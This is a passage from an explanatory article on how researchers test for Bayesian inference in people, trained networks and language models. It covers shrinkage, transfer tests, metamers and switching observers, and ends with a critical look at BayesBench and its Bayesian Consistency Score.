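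A prior with sharp limits also biases estimates of logs that lie exactly on a limit. Suppose the worker considers every length up to 60 cm equally likely and reports the posterior mean. For a 60 cm log, the worker's estimates average about 0.9σ too short, which is 0.9 cm when the noise is 1 cm and 0.09 cm when it is 0.1 cm. This bias shrinks in proportion to the noise, while the pull of a bell-shaped prior shrinks with the square of the noise, so the bias fades more slowly as the noise falls. Experiments often draw their stimuli from a range with sharp ends. If the system has learned exactly where those ends are, the trial formula overestimates the number of trials needed there, though rounding and gain errors can still hide the bias.

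A system that estimates many unknowns may have plenty of data about some and very little about others. *Finite samples inference and critical dimension for stochastically linear models* (2022) explains that the prior's influence depends on how the Fisher information compares with the prior's precision. Even when overall accuracy is high, the prior may still influence the estimates of poorly measured quantities, so those are the ones to test.

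Bochkina's review describes conditions under which a posterior based on a wrong model of the noise still settles on the best-fitting value, although its width no longer matches the actual error. If the worker believes each glance has 5 cm of noise when it really has 10 cm, the average of many glances still approaches the true length, but the worker is twice as confident as the data justify. Someone who saw only the estimates could not detect the prior or the overconfidence.

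Philosophers have used related results to defend the view that people may start from very different priors. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, in which two observers of the same endless stream of data come to agree about the future. Both can expect this only if neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* records the objection that agreement may take too long to arrive.

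Pruss (2012) adds that the influence of priors disappears only to the extent that the probabilities have converged to 0 or 1, and that subtracting one probability from another is a poor way to compare them. Suppose two people give a hypothesis prior probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, then see evidence that is 10,000 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Their probabilities become 0.9999 and 0.9991, which are almost the same, but their odds still differ by a factor of nine. If a system reported its odds accurately, they would therefore still show some effect of its prior that a single best guess would not.

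### The drummers who did not shrink

A study by Cicchini and colleagues (2012) shows how misleading an absence of shrinkage can be. They tested five expert drummers, four string players and six people without musical training, using the same three ranges of intervals that Jazayeri and Shadlen used. Two flashes marked each interval, and people reproduced it by holding down a key. Everyone did 220 trials in each range, with no feedback after individual trials.

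The untrained people had an average prior weight of 0.62, and the string players also shrank their estimates. The drummers' average answers were virtually correct in all three ranges, and they reproduced an interval of about 850 ms the same way whichever range it came from. When tones replaced the flashes, all three groups answered almost correctly.

These slopes alone don't establish that drummers lack a prior, or that people use one for flashes but not for tones. Cicchini and colleagues also measured timing precision in a separate task, where a prior for duration should not affect the result. People saw three flashes, the first and last a second apart, and judged whether the middle one came closer in time to the first or the last. The noise, as a share of the interval, was 0.06 for the drummers, 0.11 for the string players and 0.15 for the untrained group. It was lower for tones than for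 flashes in every group.

A Bayesian model that used these measurements as its noise levels predicted low shrinkage for the drummers and much more for the untrained people. Its best version accounted for 95% of the variance in shrinkage. A model without a prior fits the drummers about as well, but it predicts no shrinkage for anyone. The evidence for Bayesian inference therefore comes from how shrinkage varies with noise across groups and senses, with the drummers providing the low-noise data.

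The exact prior is less certain. If the prior is as wide as the spread of the middle range, about 112 ms, the Gaussian formula gives prior weights of about 0.17 for the drummers, 0.41 for the string players and 0.56 for the untrained people. A Bayesian drummer's estimates should still shrink a little, and the untrained people's estimates shrank slightly more than the formula predicts. Cicchini and colleagues' version of Jazayeri and Shadlen's model, whose prior follows the actual range, also predicted too little shrinkage overall and explained only 36% of the variance. Using a Gaussian prior with a fixed standard deviation of 120 ms raised this to 76%.

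The version that reached 95% gives noisier people a narrower prior. *Musical training generalises across modalities and reveals efficient and adaptive mechanisms* (Aagten-Murphy, Cappagli and Burr, 2014) quotes its rule for the best prior variance, 2σₛ² − σ², where σₛ is the spread of the intervals. For the middle range, this changes the three prior weights to about 0.10, 0.35 and 0.65, which is closer to the results. However, the rule follows only if the spread of people's answers matches the width of the posterior. The firewood worker's answers vary less than that, and the worker's best prior is as wide as the spread of the logs, whatever the noise. The model also needed a minimum width of 90 ms, which the researchers chose to fit the data. The study is good evidence that shrinkage follows precision, but weaker evidence that people choose their priors by this rule.

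Shrinkage also let the string players make up for their noisier timing. Their timing noise was nearly twice the drummers', but their total error, which combines bias and scatter, was the same, at about 12% of the interval. The drummers had little bias, while the string players had more bias but less scatter.

Aagten-Murphy and colleagues followed this up with 33 people, a third of them expert musicians with at least nine years of training. The experts' estimates shrank less than the others', and the type of instrument made no detectable difference, though each instrument group was small. As Bayesian inference predicts, shrinkage increased when the researchers narrowed the range of intervals from 704 to 352 and then 176 ms around the same mean, and it did not depend on the number of different intervals within a range.

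Narrowing the range can therefore expose shrinkage in an accurate system without degrading its input. If the worker's noise is 0.1 cm, reducing the standard deviation of the logs' lengths from 10 to 1 cm cuts the required number of trials from 40,000 to 400, provided the worker learns the new spread. Narrowing the range does not expose shrinkage in a system that reads exact labels.

A lack of shrinkage counts against Bayesian inference only if the noise is large enough for a Bayesian to shrink noticeably. If the noise is a hundredth of the spread of the stimuli, a Bayesian and a system without a prior would both produce a slope of 1.00. If the noise is half the spread, the same slope is strong evidence that the system is not a Bayesian that knows the noise and the spread. Researchers therefore need to measure the noise independently, or add some.

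For people, a discrimination task like the one with three flashes can provide the measurement. Repeating the same input is less useful for a neural network with no random component, because the network will give the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. The experimenter would instead have to vary irrelevant details, such as a line's position in an image, and measure how much the answers vary for lines of the same length.

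### What does adding noise test?

Adding noise lets a prior noticeably affect the answers, but it may also change how the system does the task. Suppose a worker who normally copies the labels finds some smudged and judges those logs by eye instead, and these answers shrink toward 50 cm. This shows that the worker uses something like a prior when judging by eye, but not how the worker reads clean labels.

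The experimenter could instead keep the labels readable but add random errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A worker who doesn't know about the errors will copy the labels, as a Bayesian who trusted them would. With feedback, the worker could learn that the labels are unreliable, but could also learn the rule "take four-fifths and add ten". A fairer test would show how reliable each label is, for example by its print quality, and include reliability levels on which the worker has had no feedback.

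In some conditions of the language-model study, Ma, Wang and Fountas blurred the images, which removes information. In another, they told the model in the prompt that the data were noisy and that it should behave like a Bayesian observer. Because the prompt leaves the evidence intact, a larger prior weight in that condition may show only that the model follows instructions. Blur may also make lines look longer or shorter as well as less distinct, and so change the gain along with the noise.

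Adding noise in small steps can help show whether the process has changed. If one Bayesian process handles every noise level, a single prior variance should explain all the slopes, provided the noise is measured separately. In the woodpile, the prior weight should rise from 0.01 at a noise of 1 cm to 0.04 at 2 cm, 0.2 at 5 cm and 0.5 at 10 cm. A worker who switches from reading labels to judging by eye would show no shrinkage while the labels are legible, then a sudden jump in shrinkage. Near the switch, some answers would be exactly right and others rough guesses. Cicchini and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people and senses that already differed in precision, but drummers and untrained people may differ in more than their timing noise.

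## Which behavioural experiments separate Bayesian inference from its rivals?

Even when a task is noisy enough for a prior to matter, a system that combines a prior with each observation may answer just like one that has memorised a good rule. *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (Maloney and Mamassian, 2009) therefore calls near-ideal performance a necessary but weak test. The paper describes a process that combines perceptual cues almost perfectly but bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory. This process learns by trial and error which response to give to each stimulus, and keeps a separate look-up table for each pairing of prior and noise.

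Some better tests change the task in a way that helps a system with a separate prior and likelihood more than one that has learned a fixed mapping from input to answer. Others measure features of the answers that don't show up in the average.

### Bayesian transfer

Maloney and Mamassian proposed testing whether people can immediately apply what they have learned to a new combination of conditions. Psychologists call this Bayesian transfer.

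Suppose the firewood worker handles oak and birch logs. Both average 50 cm in length, with a standard deviation of 10 cm for oak and 5 cm for birch. The worker practises with feedback on oak in good light, oak at dusk and birch in good light. If the noise is 5 cm in good light and 10 cm at dusk, the best weights on the glance in these three conditions are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The worker then judges birch at dusk for the first time, without feedback.

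A worker who has separate estimates of the prior for birch and the noise at dusk can combine them immediately. The weight on the observation is 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, so the worker's average answer for a 60 cm log is 52 cm. A worker who relies on look-up tables has no table for birch at dusk. If this worker borrows the table for oak at dusk, or the one for birch in good light, the weight is 0.5 and the average answer is 55 cm. Only practice with feedback would bring this down to 52 cm.

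In a 2014 experiment by Sato and Kording, people spent 400 trials estimating positions under one prior, with both a precise and an imprecise cue. The prior then changed, and for 200 trials they saw only one of the two cues. When the other cue came back, without feedback, people immediately gave it a different weight than before. They had never practised using that cue with the new prior, so a lookup table learned separately for each pairing of prior and cue can't explain the change.

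Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, made the task harder. Participants looked for an octopus hidden on a screen. White and black octopuses had different average positions, and one colour's positions varied more than the other's. Eight dots scattered around the true position served as a noisy cue. The dots had a standard deviation of 0.6% or 3% of the screen's width in the first three blocks of 300 trials, and the last two blocks added a spread of 6%. For the more variable octopus, whose positions had a standard deviation of 2.5%, an ideal observer would give the centre of the dots a weight of about 0.99, 0.85 and 0.58 at the three spreads.

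In the first experiment, 26 people did not give the new, widest cloud a significantly lower weight than the medium one (p = 0.103). They had learned the priors, because on trials without dots their guesses were centred almost exactly where they should have been and had nearly the right spread. In a second experiment, 12 new people heard beforehand that one octopus tends to stay in a particular area while the other moves quite a bit. They gave the widest cloud less weight than the medium one (p = 0.034), although the hint was about the priors, not the dots.

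Both groups still relied on the medium and wide clouds far more than an ideal observer would. So did a third group, who saw all three spreads from the start, so the difficulty did not come only from the transfer. Kiryakova and colleagues explained much of the excess with a model that includes only people's internal noise in using the cue. People may have allowed only for their own error in locating the centre of the dots, and overlooked that the centre of eight widely scattered dots is itself a poor guide to where the octopus is. A Bayesian with that mistaken belief would also fail the test.

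Participants in the second experiment could also have succeeded by learning the new weight through practice, since they kept getting feedback. The lack of a significant change in the weights between the last two blocks does not rule this out, because each block held 100 trials with the new cloud, and learning in the first dozen would hardly show.

A system can also pass a transfer test without combining a prior and a likelihood. In the woodpile example, the weight for oak in good light is 0.8. Dusk lowers it by 0.3, and so does switching to birch. A worker who subtracts both amounts gets 0.2 for birch at dusk, which is the Bayesian answer. Similarly, someone who has learned to trust dots less when they are more scattered can apply that rule to a wider cloud.

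The test has an advantage with trained networks, because an experimenter can rule out learning by practice by freezing the weights before the new condition. A language model can also learn from its prompt, so each test question would need a fresh prompt. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, trained networks on some levels of signal strength or noise and tested them on others. To test interpolation, they trained on the lowest and highest of five levels and tested on the three in between. To test extrapolation, they trained on the lowest two and tested on the other three. Recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, tracked a changing quantity accurately even at noise levels that were not in their training data.

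Kalburge and Lengyel do not accept such success as proof of Bayesian inference. In Orhan and Ma's test, a frozen network's internal layer supplied a new network that also received a third signal. Kalburge and Lengyel replaced the frozen network with a "copycat" whose internal layer simply passes its inputs on, and the new network did just as well. The original signals contain everything needed to work out how uncertain they are, so the new network can do the inference itself. Good performance may therefore come from the part trained for the new task. Requiring a network to handle a new combination with no added training is a stricter test.

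### Using one prior in two tasks

If the worker holds a prior over log lengths, the worker should be able to use it to answer other questions, such as what fraction of logs exceed 60 cm (about 16%). The child with the memorised rule has no basis for an answer. A researcher could therefore infer the prior from one task and use it to predict behaviour in another.

In *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013) reconstructed people's priors over faces from many simple choices, much as tomography reconstructs a solid object from many flat scans. They varied computer-generated faces along two dimensions, the main ways in which a large sample of scanned faces differed in shape. A person's prior describes how probable that person considers each combination of these features.

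Ten people did two tasks. In one, they picked the more familiar of two faces. The model observer for this task picks the face with the higher prior probability. In the other, they picked the odd one out of three faces. The model observer for this task compares three possibilities, in each of which two of the faces are noisy views of a single face and the third is someone else. In 90% of these trials the three faces were equally far apart on the map, so the choice had to depend on the prior rather than on physical similarity. Two faces from a densely populated part of the map are more likely to belong to different people, so one of them is probably the odd one out.

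The maps differed greatly between people, but each person's two maps were much more alike. They were most alike for people who answered consistently when they saw the same faces again. A map from the familiarity task predicted odd-one-out choices about as well as a map from the odd-one-out task itself.

Houlsby and colleagues then tested simpler explanations:

- People might pick the most familiar or the least familiar face as the odd one out. Both rules predicted their choices significantly worse.
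- The details of the maps might be accidental. Replacing each map with a single bell curve of the same mean and spread made the predictions worse in both tasks.
- People might have learned a direct mapping from faces to responses. A standard machine-learning classifier fitted to do this predicted choices less well than the maps did, clearly in the familiarity task (p = 0.023) and marginally in the other (p = 0.076).

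The classifier also could not predict one task from the other, because a mapping from pairs of faces to "more familiar" does not specify how to choose among three. This is better evidence for a separate store of knowledge than a good fit in a single task.

It is less clear that people use this store as a prior in Bayes' rule. They might just see finer differences between faces of a familiar kind, as efficient coding would predict. Two familiar-looking faces would then seem less alike than two unfamiliar ones, and people would pick one of the familiar pair as the odd one out without weighing hypotheses. Houlsby and colleagues simulated perceptual distortions of the map and found them unlikely to create a false match between tasks. However, a distortion that follows familiarity would be a more serious rival than an arbitrary one. The study was also small, and people gave the same answer to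 a repeated odd-one-out trial only 62% of the time.

Researchers can't run this kind of test on a network that outputs only a length estimate. The network would need a second output, and training one raises the copycat problem again. A language model can answer both kinds of question without further training. A researcher could infer a prior from its length estimates, then ask it how common logs over 60 cm are, or which of two logs is more typical of the supply. If its answers matched the inferred prior, that would suggest that the estimates and the answers draw on the same information, provided the prompt doesn't state the distribution outright.

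### Changing the prior and the cost together

A Bayesian's answers depend on the product of its prior, likelihood and loss, so the prior is hard to infer from behaviour. *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers* (Sohn and Jazayeri, 2021) uses this ambiguity to test two accounts of how people come to make good decisions under uncertainty. In the first, people build separate internal models of how common each stimulus is (the prior) and of the penalty for each error (the loss). In the second, they improve their responses by trial and error without either model.

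One test uses two pairs of prior and cost that call for the same responses. Sohn and Jazayeri call such pairs metamers, after the colour-science term for physically different lights that look the same. When the experimenter switches from one pair to the other, someone who has only learned a set of responses has no reason to change them, but someone with separate models of the prior and the cost has to relearn both and may make errors while doing so.

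The earlier example of moving the woodpile's bell curve from the prior into the loss provides such a pair. Suppose the supplier switches to logs of every length from 0 to 100 cm in equal numbers, and at the same time errors start to cost less the further a log's length is from 50 cm. If the two changes match, the best answers stay the same. But a worker who notices one change before the other will give different answers for a while:

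| What the worker has learned so far | Answer to an impression of 70 cm |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 66 cm |
| The new lengths only | 70 cm |
| The new penalties only | 63.3 cm |
| Both changes | 66 cm |

With the new lengths and the old penalties, the worker has no reason to shrink the impression. With the old lengths and the new penalties, the worker shrinks it too far, because the bell curve is used as both the prior and the penalty. The child's answer stays at 66 throughout. Trial-and-error learning would not change it either, apart from random variation, because no other answer gets better feedback on average.

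Sohn and Jazayeri tried this test on two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian models, interval timing and visuomotor rotation. In visuomotor rotation, a cursor moves at an angle to the hand and people learn to compensate. The results supported the Bayesian learning strategy in timing but not in visuomotor rotation. By the logic of the test, people were sensitive to the hidden change in the timing task, as they should be if they keep track of the prior and the cost separately. Their behaviour in visuomotor rotation showed no such sensitivity, and a set of responses learned by trial and error would be enough to explain it.

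The timing result bears on a possibility that Jazayeri and Shadlen raised after the flash experiment, that the brain directly learns the curve from measurements to estimates. People who had learned only this curve would not react to a switch between metamers. But people might use separate models to work out a new curve whenever conditions change, and then read each answer off that curve. They would pass the test without applying Bayes' rule on each trial, because the test concerns how people learn their responses.

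The negative result is harder to interpret. A person with separate models might not notice that the distribution had changed, or might learn both changes at a matching pace, so that the errors cancel and the answers stay close to 66. A positive result is also ambiguous, because new stimuli could briefly disrupt the answers of a system that has no models, for instance if it has had little practice with logs near 0 or 100 cm. The size and direction of the deviation help distinguish these cases, since the table gives exact predictions for each order of learning.

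A frozen network can't react to the switch, so its failure to react isn't evidence about how it works. The experimenter would have to keep training it and record its answers along the way. A network that has learned only the best rule should stay near that rule on average.

A language model can be tested the same way with a prompt, without any waiting. The experimenter describes the new lengths, the new penalties or both, and compares the answers with 70, 63.3 and 66 cm. A system that can change one part at a time should produce all three. But it might do so by recognising a textbook problem and writing out the formula. That would be explicit Bayesian computation in the text, but the model may not judge lengths that way when nobody mentions penalties.

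### Averages can hide switching

In the memory-replacement model, estimates match the Bayesian worker's on average, even though no individual estimate is shifted partway toward the mean. A worker who reports the impression on 80% of trials and says 50 cm on the other 20% averages 66 cm for a 70 cm log, the same as the Bayesian worker.

This worker's answers form one cluster around 70 and a spike at 50, with hardly any near the average. Their variance is

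0.8 × 25 + 0.16 × (s − 50)²

which gives a standard deviation of 4.5 cm for a 50 cm log, 6 cm for a 60 cm log and 9.2 cm for a 70 cm log, against 4 cm for the Bayesian's answers to any log. The difference is therefore clearest for stimuli far from the prior mean. Near it, the two clusters merge.

*A Switching Observer for Human Perceptual Estimation* (Laquitaine and Gardner, 2018) reports this pattern in people. In one of its two tasks, 12 people watched a cloud of moving dots and turned a dial to show its direction. Only 6%, 12% or 24% of the dots moved together, and the rest moved at random. The directions always averaged 225°, but their standard deviation was 10°, 20°, 40° or 80°, depending on the block. After each answer, the screen showed the true direction.

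Laquitaine and Gardner asked people to estimate the direction in which dots were moving. The mean and variability of the answers agreed extremely well with a basic Bayesian model, and on their own would have supported Bayesian inference. But the full distributions often had two peaks, one near the prior mean and one near the direction suggested by the dots. A switching observer, which uses either the prior or the evidence on each trial, explained the data better than the basic Bayesian model and several other Bayesian models.

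The switching observer chooses the prior with a probability of

strength of prior / (strength of prior + strength of evidence)

where strength measures how tightly each distribution is concentrated, much as precision does for a bell curve. In the woodpile this is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, exactly the Bayesian prior weight. The average answer will therefore shift correctly with every change in the noise or the spread of the logs. Even the tests that vary noise, which the child fails, can't distinguish this observer from a Bayesian if the researcher records only averages. The observer does need to know how reliable its prior and its evidence are, so it has some of the ingredients of Bayesian inference without the multiplication. Its answers are also less accurate, since it throws away either the prior or the evidence every time.

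Chan (2023), in *Investigation of switching thresholds in the Switching Observer model*, refitted data from five of the 12 participants. The switching model fit all five better than the basic Bayesian model did. A hybrid, which sometimes combines prior and evidence and sometimes switches between them, fit slightly better still. In the condition with the widest prior and the weakest motion, Bayesian combination accounted for 23% of one person's answers and 97% of another's in the hybrid's fit. The second person's answers were so scattered that any separate peaks had blurred together, and all three models looked nearly the same. Chan found no general pattern in when people switched, so it is hard to tell whether the hybrid describes two real strategies or is just flexible enough to fit the data.

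Two peaks in people's estimates can also arise in other ways. *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance* reports an experiment in which people judged whether dots moved clockwise or anticlockwise of a boundary and estimated their direction. Before training, 63% of the distributions of estimates had two peaks, typically one on each side of the boundary. These peaks reflected the category people had chosen, not a prior mean. *Fractional neural sampling as a theory of spatiotemporal probabilistic computations* offers a Bayesian account of the peaks in Laquitaine and Gardner's task. In this model, a patch of activity moves around a simulated neural circuit, and its position at any moment is a sample of the perceived direction. The samples can cluster around two directions even when the standard Bayesian calculation predicts a single peak.

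A simpler possibility is that the evidence varies more than the experimenter assumes. If the worker blinks during a fifth of the glances and sees nothing, the right answer on those trials is 50 cm. The answers would then form two clusters even though the worker followed Bayes' rule every time. When only 6% of the dots move together, people may well miss the motion on some trials. Asking them after each answer whether they saw any motion would help test this.

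In *Visual statistical learning and integration of perceptual priors are intact*, Richards, Karvelis and colleagues (2020) came to the opposite conclusion about switching. They tested 17 adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 30 without it. Participants estimated the direction of dots that all moved together but were often barely visible. On 58% of the trials with dots, the dots moved in one of two directions, 32° on either side of a central angle. Nobody told the participants this, but their estimates shifted toward these two directions. On trials with no dots, people who reported seeing some chose directions near the two common ones about two and a half to three times as often as they would have if their answers were evenly spread.

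Richards and colleagues compared four Bayesian models with four models in which each answer comes from the prior or the evidence alone. A Bayesian model fitted best in both groups, but the fit was imperfect. The winning model also draws a fraction of its answers straight from the prior, so it is partly a switching model, like Chan's hybrid. The two experiments differed in the shape of the prior, the kind of noise and the amount of feedback, any of which might affect whether people combine the prior and the evidence or switch between them.

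For a network with no random component, the experimenter would have to present many noisy versions of the same stimulus and check whether the answers form one cluster or two. A language model usually samples its words from a probability distribution, so a researcher with access to the probabilities can read off the distribution of answers. However, a bias toward round numbers could also create peaks in that distribution, so a peak at 50 could reflect either a prior mean or this bias.

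### Testing many combinations

The subtracting worker passed the transfer test because the experiment had only two priors and two noise levels. With four of each, the same trick fails. The Gaussian formula gives these weights on the glance:

| Prior SD | Noise 2.5 cm | Noise 5 cm | Noise 10 cm | Noise 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 5 cm | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
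| 10 cm | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 20 cm | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Raising the noise from 2.5 to 5 cm lowers the weight by 0.30 under the narrowest prior but by only 0.04 under the widest, so a rule that subtracts a fixed amount cannot reproduce the weights. The weights are equal along each diagonal because doubling both the prior's spread and the noise leaves the weight unchanged. A rule that fits a few cells by chance is unlikely to fit all sixteen.

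Smaller designs mostly show whether weights move in the right direction. *Temporal stability of Bayesian belief updating in perceptual decision-making* describes a two-by-two experiment in which people relied more on the evidence when the prior was wide and less when the evidence was noisy, as they should. But their weights differed significantly from the ideal ones in three of the four conditions. Many rules, including the subtracting worker's, would produce shifts in the right direction.

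Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, call for much larger experimental designs. Like Griffiths and colleagues, they separate the problem a mind solves from the steps it uses to solve it, which the vision scientist David Marr called the computational and algorithmic levels. Their hypothesis is that cognition uses explicit Bayesian computation. The prior and the assumed rewards may be wrong, as long as the steps include Bayes' rule. Some models based on amortised inference or sampling count as non-explicit, even if researchers designed them to solve a Bayesian problem.

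To test the Bayesian hypothesis on a task, researchers fit models that apply Bayes' rule and models that do not, and see which kind fits best. Xue and Rahnev recommend a simple task with many conditions, in which people would judge the tilt of a striped patch under four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast (64 conditions in total). Only a few models are plausible for such a simple task, and testing this many conditions makes it possible to tell them apart.

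A worked case shows what the three factors add. Suppose that each patch tilts 2° to the left or right, and that right tilts are three times as common. A Bayesian should answer "right" whenever the impression exceeds

−(noise variance / 4) × log(3)

where the 4 is twice the tilt. With noise of 2°, the threshold is −1.1°. With noise of 4°, it is −4.4°, so the Bayesian answers "right" even for patches that look clearly tilted to the left. A person who learned one threshold for each prior and kept it at every contrast would not show this change. If a correct "left" now earns three times as much as a correct "right", the reward cancels the prior, and the threshold should return to zero at every contrast. This is the same trade-off between prior and cost that Sohn and Jazayeri used.

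The outcome still depends on which models the researchers include. A model with a freely chosen threshold for each of the 64 conditions could copy the Bayesian pattern exactly. Researchers would normally prefer the Bayesian model because it has far fewer free parameters, but it may not describe more accurately how the answers were produced. Xue and Rahnev accept that explicit and non-explicit models may produce identical outputs, and say that the hypothesis would then be neither supported nor rejected until new data distinguish the models.

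They consider confidence especially promising, since people who rate their confidence are often in effect reporting a probability. Suppose the worker has to say whether a log is longer than 50 cm, and gets an impression of 60 cm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the log is longer is 96% in good light but only 76% at dusk. A worker who judges confidence by how far the impression lies from 50 cm would be equally confident in both conditions.

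Xue and Rahnev cite comparisons in which models based on the strength of the evidence outperform models that apply Bayes' rule. They conclude that the algorithms behind perceptual confidence probably do not use the rule explicitly, though they call the findings preliminary. Two of the three studies they cite for this come from their own group. People might compute a correct probability and then distort it when they turn it into a rating. A Bayesian model could then fail to describe the ratings even if the earlier computation was Bayesian. Someone might also use Bayes' rule to estimate a length but a shortcut to judge how sure to be, so evidence about confidence doesn't establish whether shrinkage comes from Bayesian inference.

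An experimenter can easily run a trained network through all 64 conditions thousands of times. Researchers have already used smaller sets of conditions to score how consistently language models shift their weights in the Bayesian direction. Choosing the training conditions is harder. If training covers all 64, ordinary error reduction will push the network toward the Bayesian answer in each, and a perfect score will show only that it learned the task. The experimenter should therefore leave whole regions of the design out of training, such as every condition with the widest prior or the highest noise, because the network can fill in scattered cells from their neighbours. A good score would then show that the network's learned mapping extends well beyond its training, but amortised inference can also achieve this if the network has learned how the weights depend on the ratio of the two spreads.

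## What has been found when language models estimate lengths, distances and durations?

Language models' estimates of magnitude often shrink toward the middle of the range they have seen, as people's do. BayesBench, a set of tasks that Ma, Wang and Fountas published in December 2025, tests whether this pull behaves as Bayesian inference predicts. It adapts the methods of human experiments such as Jazayeri and Shadlen's and treats each language model as a black box. There are four tasks:

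- Marker location: say where a marker lies on a line, as a number from 0 to 1.
- Line ratio: estimate the ratio of a shorter line to a longer one.
- Maze distance: estimate the straight-line distance between the two ends of a winding path.
- Duration: estimate how long a conversation lasted from its transcript.

For the first three tasks, models received text, an image or both. The text versions showed lines as keyboard characters and described the maze path in words. The duration task used only text, so models had to infer the duration from what people said.

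The nine models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o, Llama-4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B, Mistral 24B, Phi 4 Multimodal and Gemma 3 4B. All came out in 2024 or 2025, so the results are for older models.

Each task had three sessions, with short, medium and long ranges that overlapped. Every value within a range was equally likely. The models retained nothing between questions, so each prompt included the stimuli and the model's own answers from recent trials, which gave it a chance to learn the range. The prompts asked for a number without any reasoning. GPT-5 Mini's reasoning can't be turned off, so it ran at the lowest reasoning setting.

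GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o made errors similar to or smaller than those of people who did the same tasks online. Most models did better with text than with images, except in the maze task, where the written descriptions were long and complicated. Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of line ratio showed the familiar pull toward the centre of each range.

### Can model fitting identify a Bayesian?

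Ma and colleagues fitted three kinds of observer to the answers. If s is the true value, their average answers are:

- linear observer: w·s + b
- static Bayesian observer: w·s + (1 − w)·μ, where μ is a fixed prior mean and w is the stimulus's share of the total precision
- sequential Bayesian observer: K·s + (1 − K) × previous estimate, where K depends on how noisy the observer takes the stimuli to be and how much it expects them to change

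Every observer also has random response error. Some versions work on a logarithmic scale, and some Bayesian versions multiply the estimate by a constant and add an offset.

The researchers compared the best Bayesian model with the best non-Bayesian one using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises each adjustable parameter. The evidence for Bayesian behaviour was stronger with images than with text. It was also generally stronger in more accurate language models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the exception.

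The linear and static Bayesian observers predict the same straight line whenever w is between 0 and 1. They also have the same kind of response error, so they fit any set of answers equally well, and only a penalty for the number of parameters can separate them. Adding a gain and an offset to the static observer still gives a straight line, so on the ordinary scale only the sequential versions can fit better than the linear observer. This follows from the formulas, and Ma and colleagues don't report it as a finding.

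The sequential observer also has a non-Bayesian counterpart, Thurley's running reference, so evidence for the Bayesian family could mean only that a language model's answers are biased toward recent trials.

The Bayesian family also contains more versions than the linear one, which gives it more chances to fit well by luck. AIC only partly corrects for this. With plenty of data, a model with one useless extra parameter still gets a better AIC score than the simpler, correct model about 16% of the time, and choosing the best of several such models raises that figure. As precautions, Ma and colleagues compared only the best member of each family, so that a family could not gain by adding up many mediocre fits, and gave the ordinary and logarithmic scales equal weight.

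They also don't base their argument on these fits. They accept that a shrinking slope is not enough evidence and that more complicated rules of thumb might fit the answers better in a single condition. They think it is more revealing to change the conditions and see how the answers change.

### The Bayesian Consistency Score

Ma and colleagues therefore made five changes that should increase a Bayesian's prior weight:

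- a prompt that says the data are noisy and tells the model to behave like a Bayesian observer
- a prompt that says the data are noisy and gives the range of the last ten values
- a constant blur on the images
- a blur that increases from trial to trial
- a longer history, with 20 earlier trials in the prompt

For each change, the static Bayesian observer was fitted to the model's answers before and after. The model gets +1 if its prior weight rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls. It gets 0 instead if the new prior weight is above 0.9, because it is then almost ignoring the stimulus. The Bayesian Consistency Score is the sum over the five changes, so it ranges from −5 to 5 for each task and from −15 to 15 for the three tasks with images combined.

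| Model | Line ratio | Marker location | Maze distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
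| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The fractions presumably come from averaging over resampled sets of trials. More accurate models tended to score higher, but a model's score could vary widely between tasks. Qwen 2.5 VL 32B got the maximum score for locating markers, but its prior weight mostly moved in the wrong direction when it compared lines.

The score is a better test than a single slope. For example, the child who always takes four-fifths and adds ten would not respond to blur. But the way the score treats ties favours accurate models. A system that copies the correct value in every condition has a prior weight of zero before and after each change, so it gets +1 every time and a perfect total of 15, although it uses no prior.

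Random error in real fits reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Suppose a system's true prior weight is practically zero and doesn't change. The fitted weight can't be negative, so if the error is equally likely to go either way, about half of the fits will give exactly zero. In a quarter of comparisons, both fits give zero and the system gets +1. The other three-quarters divide evenly between rises and falls, so overall the system gets +1 five times out of eight and −1 three times out of eight, for an expected total of 3.75 out of 15. If its answers are slightly too spread out, with a slope just above 1 in every condition, all the fits give zero and the total is 15 again. A system with a constant prior weight such as 0.3 would have an expected total of about 0.

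These calculations follow from the definition of the score and don't show that any of the nine models got its points this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the most accurate models but scored 0.0 on the maze, so accuracy doesn't guarantee a high score. Giving no points when the prior weight stays the same would remove part of the problem.

Some of the changes are also weak tests. One prompt asks for Bayesian behaviour, which a model could simply obey, and it contributes up to three of the 15 points. The prompt with the numerical range could work through anchoring, a tendency to answer near any number in the prompt. When Ma and colleagues gave a misleading range in another condition, errors generally increased. Both an anchoring system and a Bayesian system that believed the prompt would make those errors.

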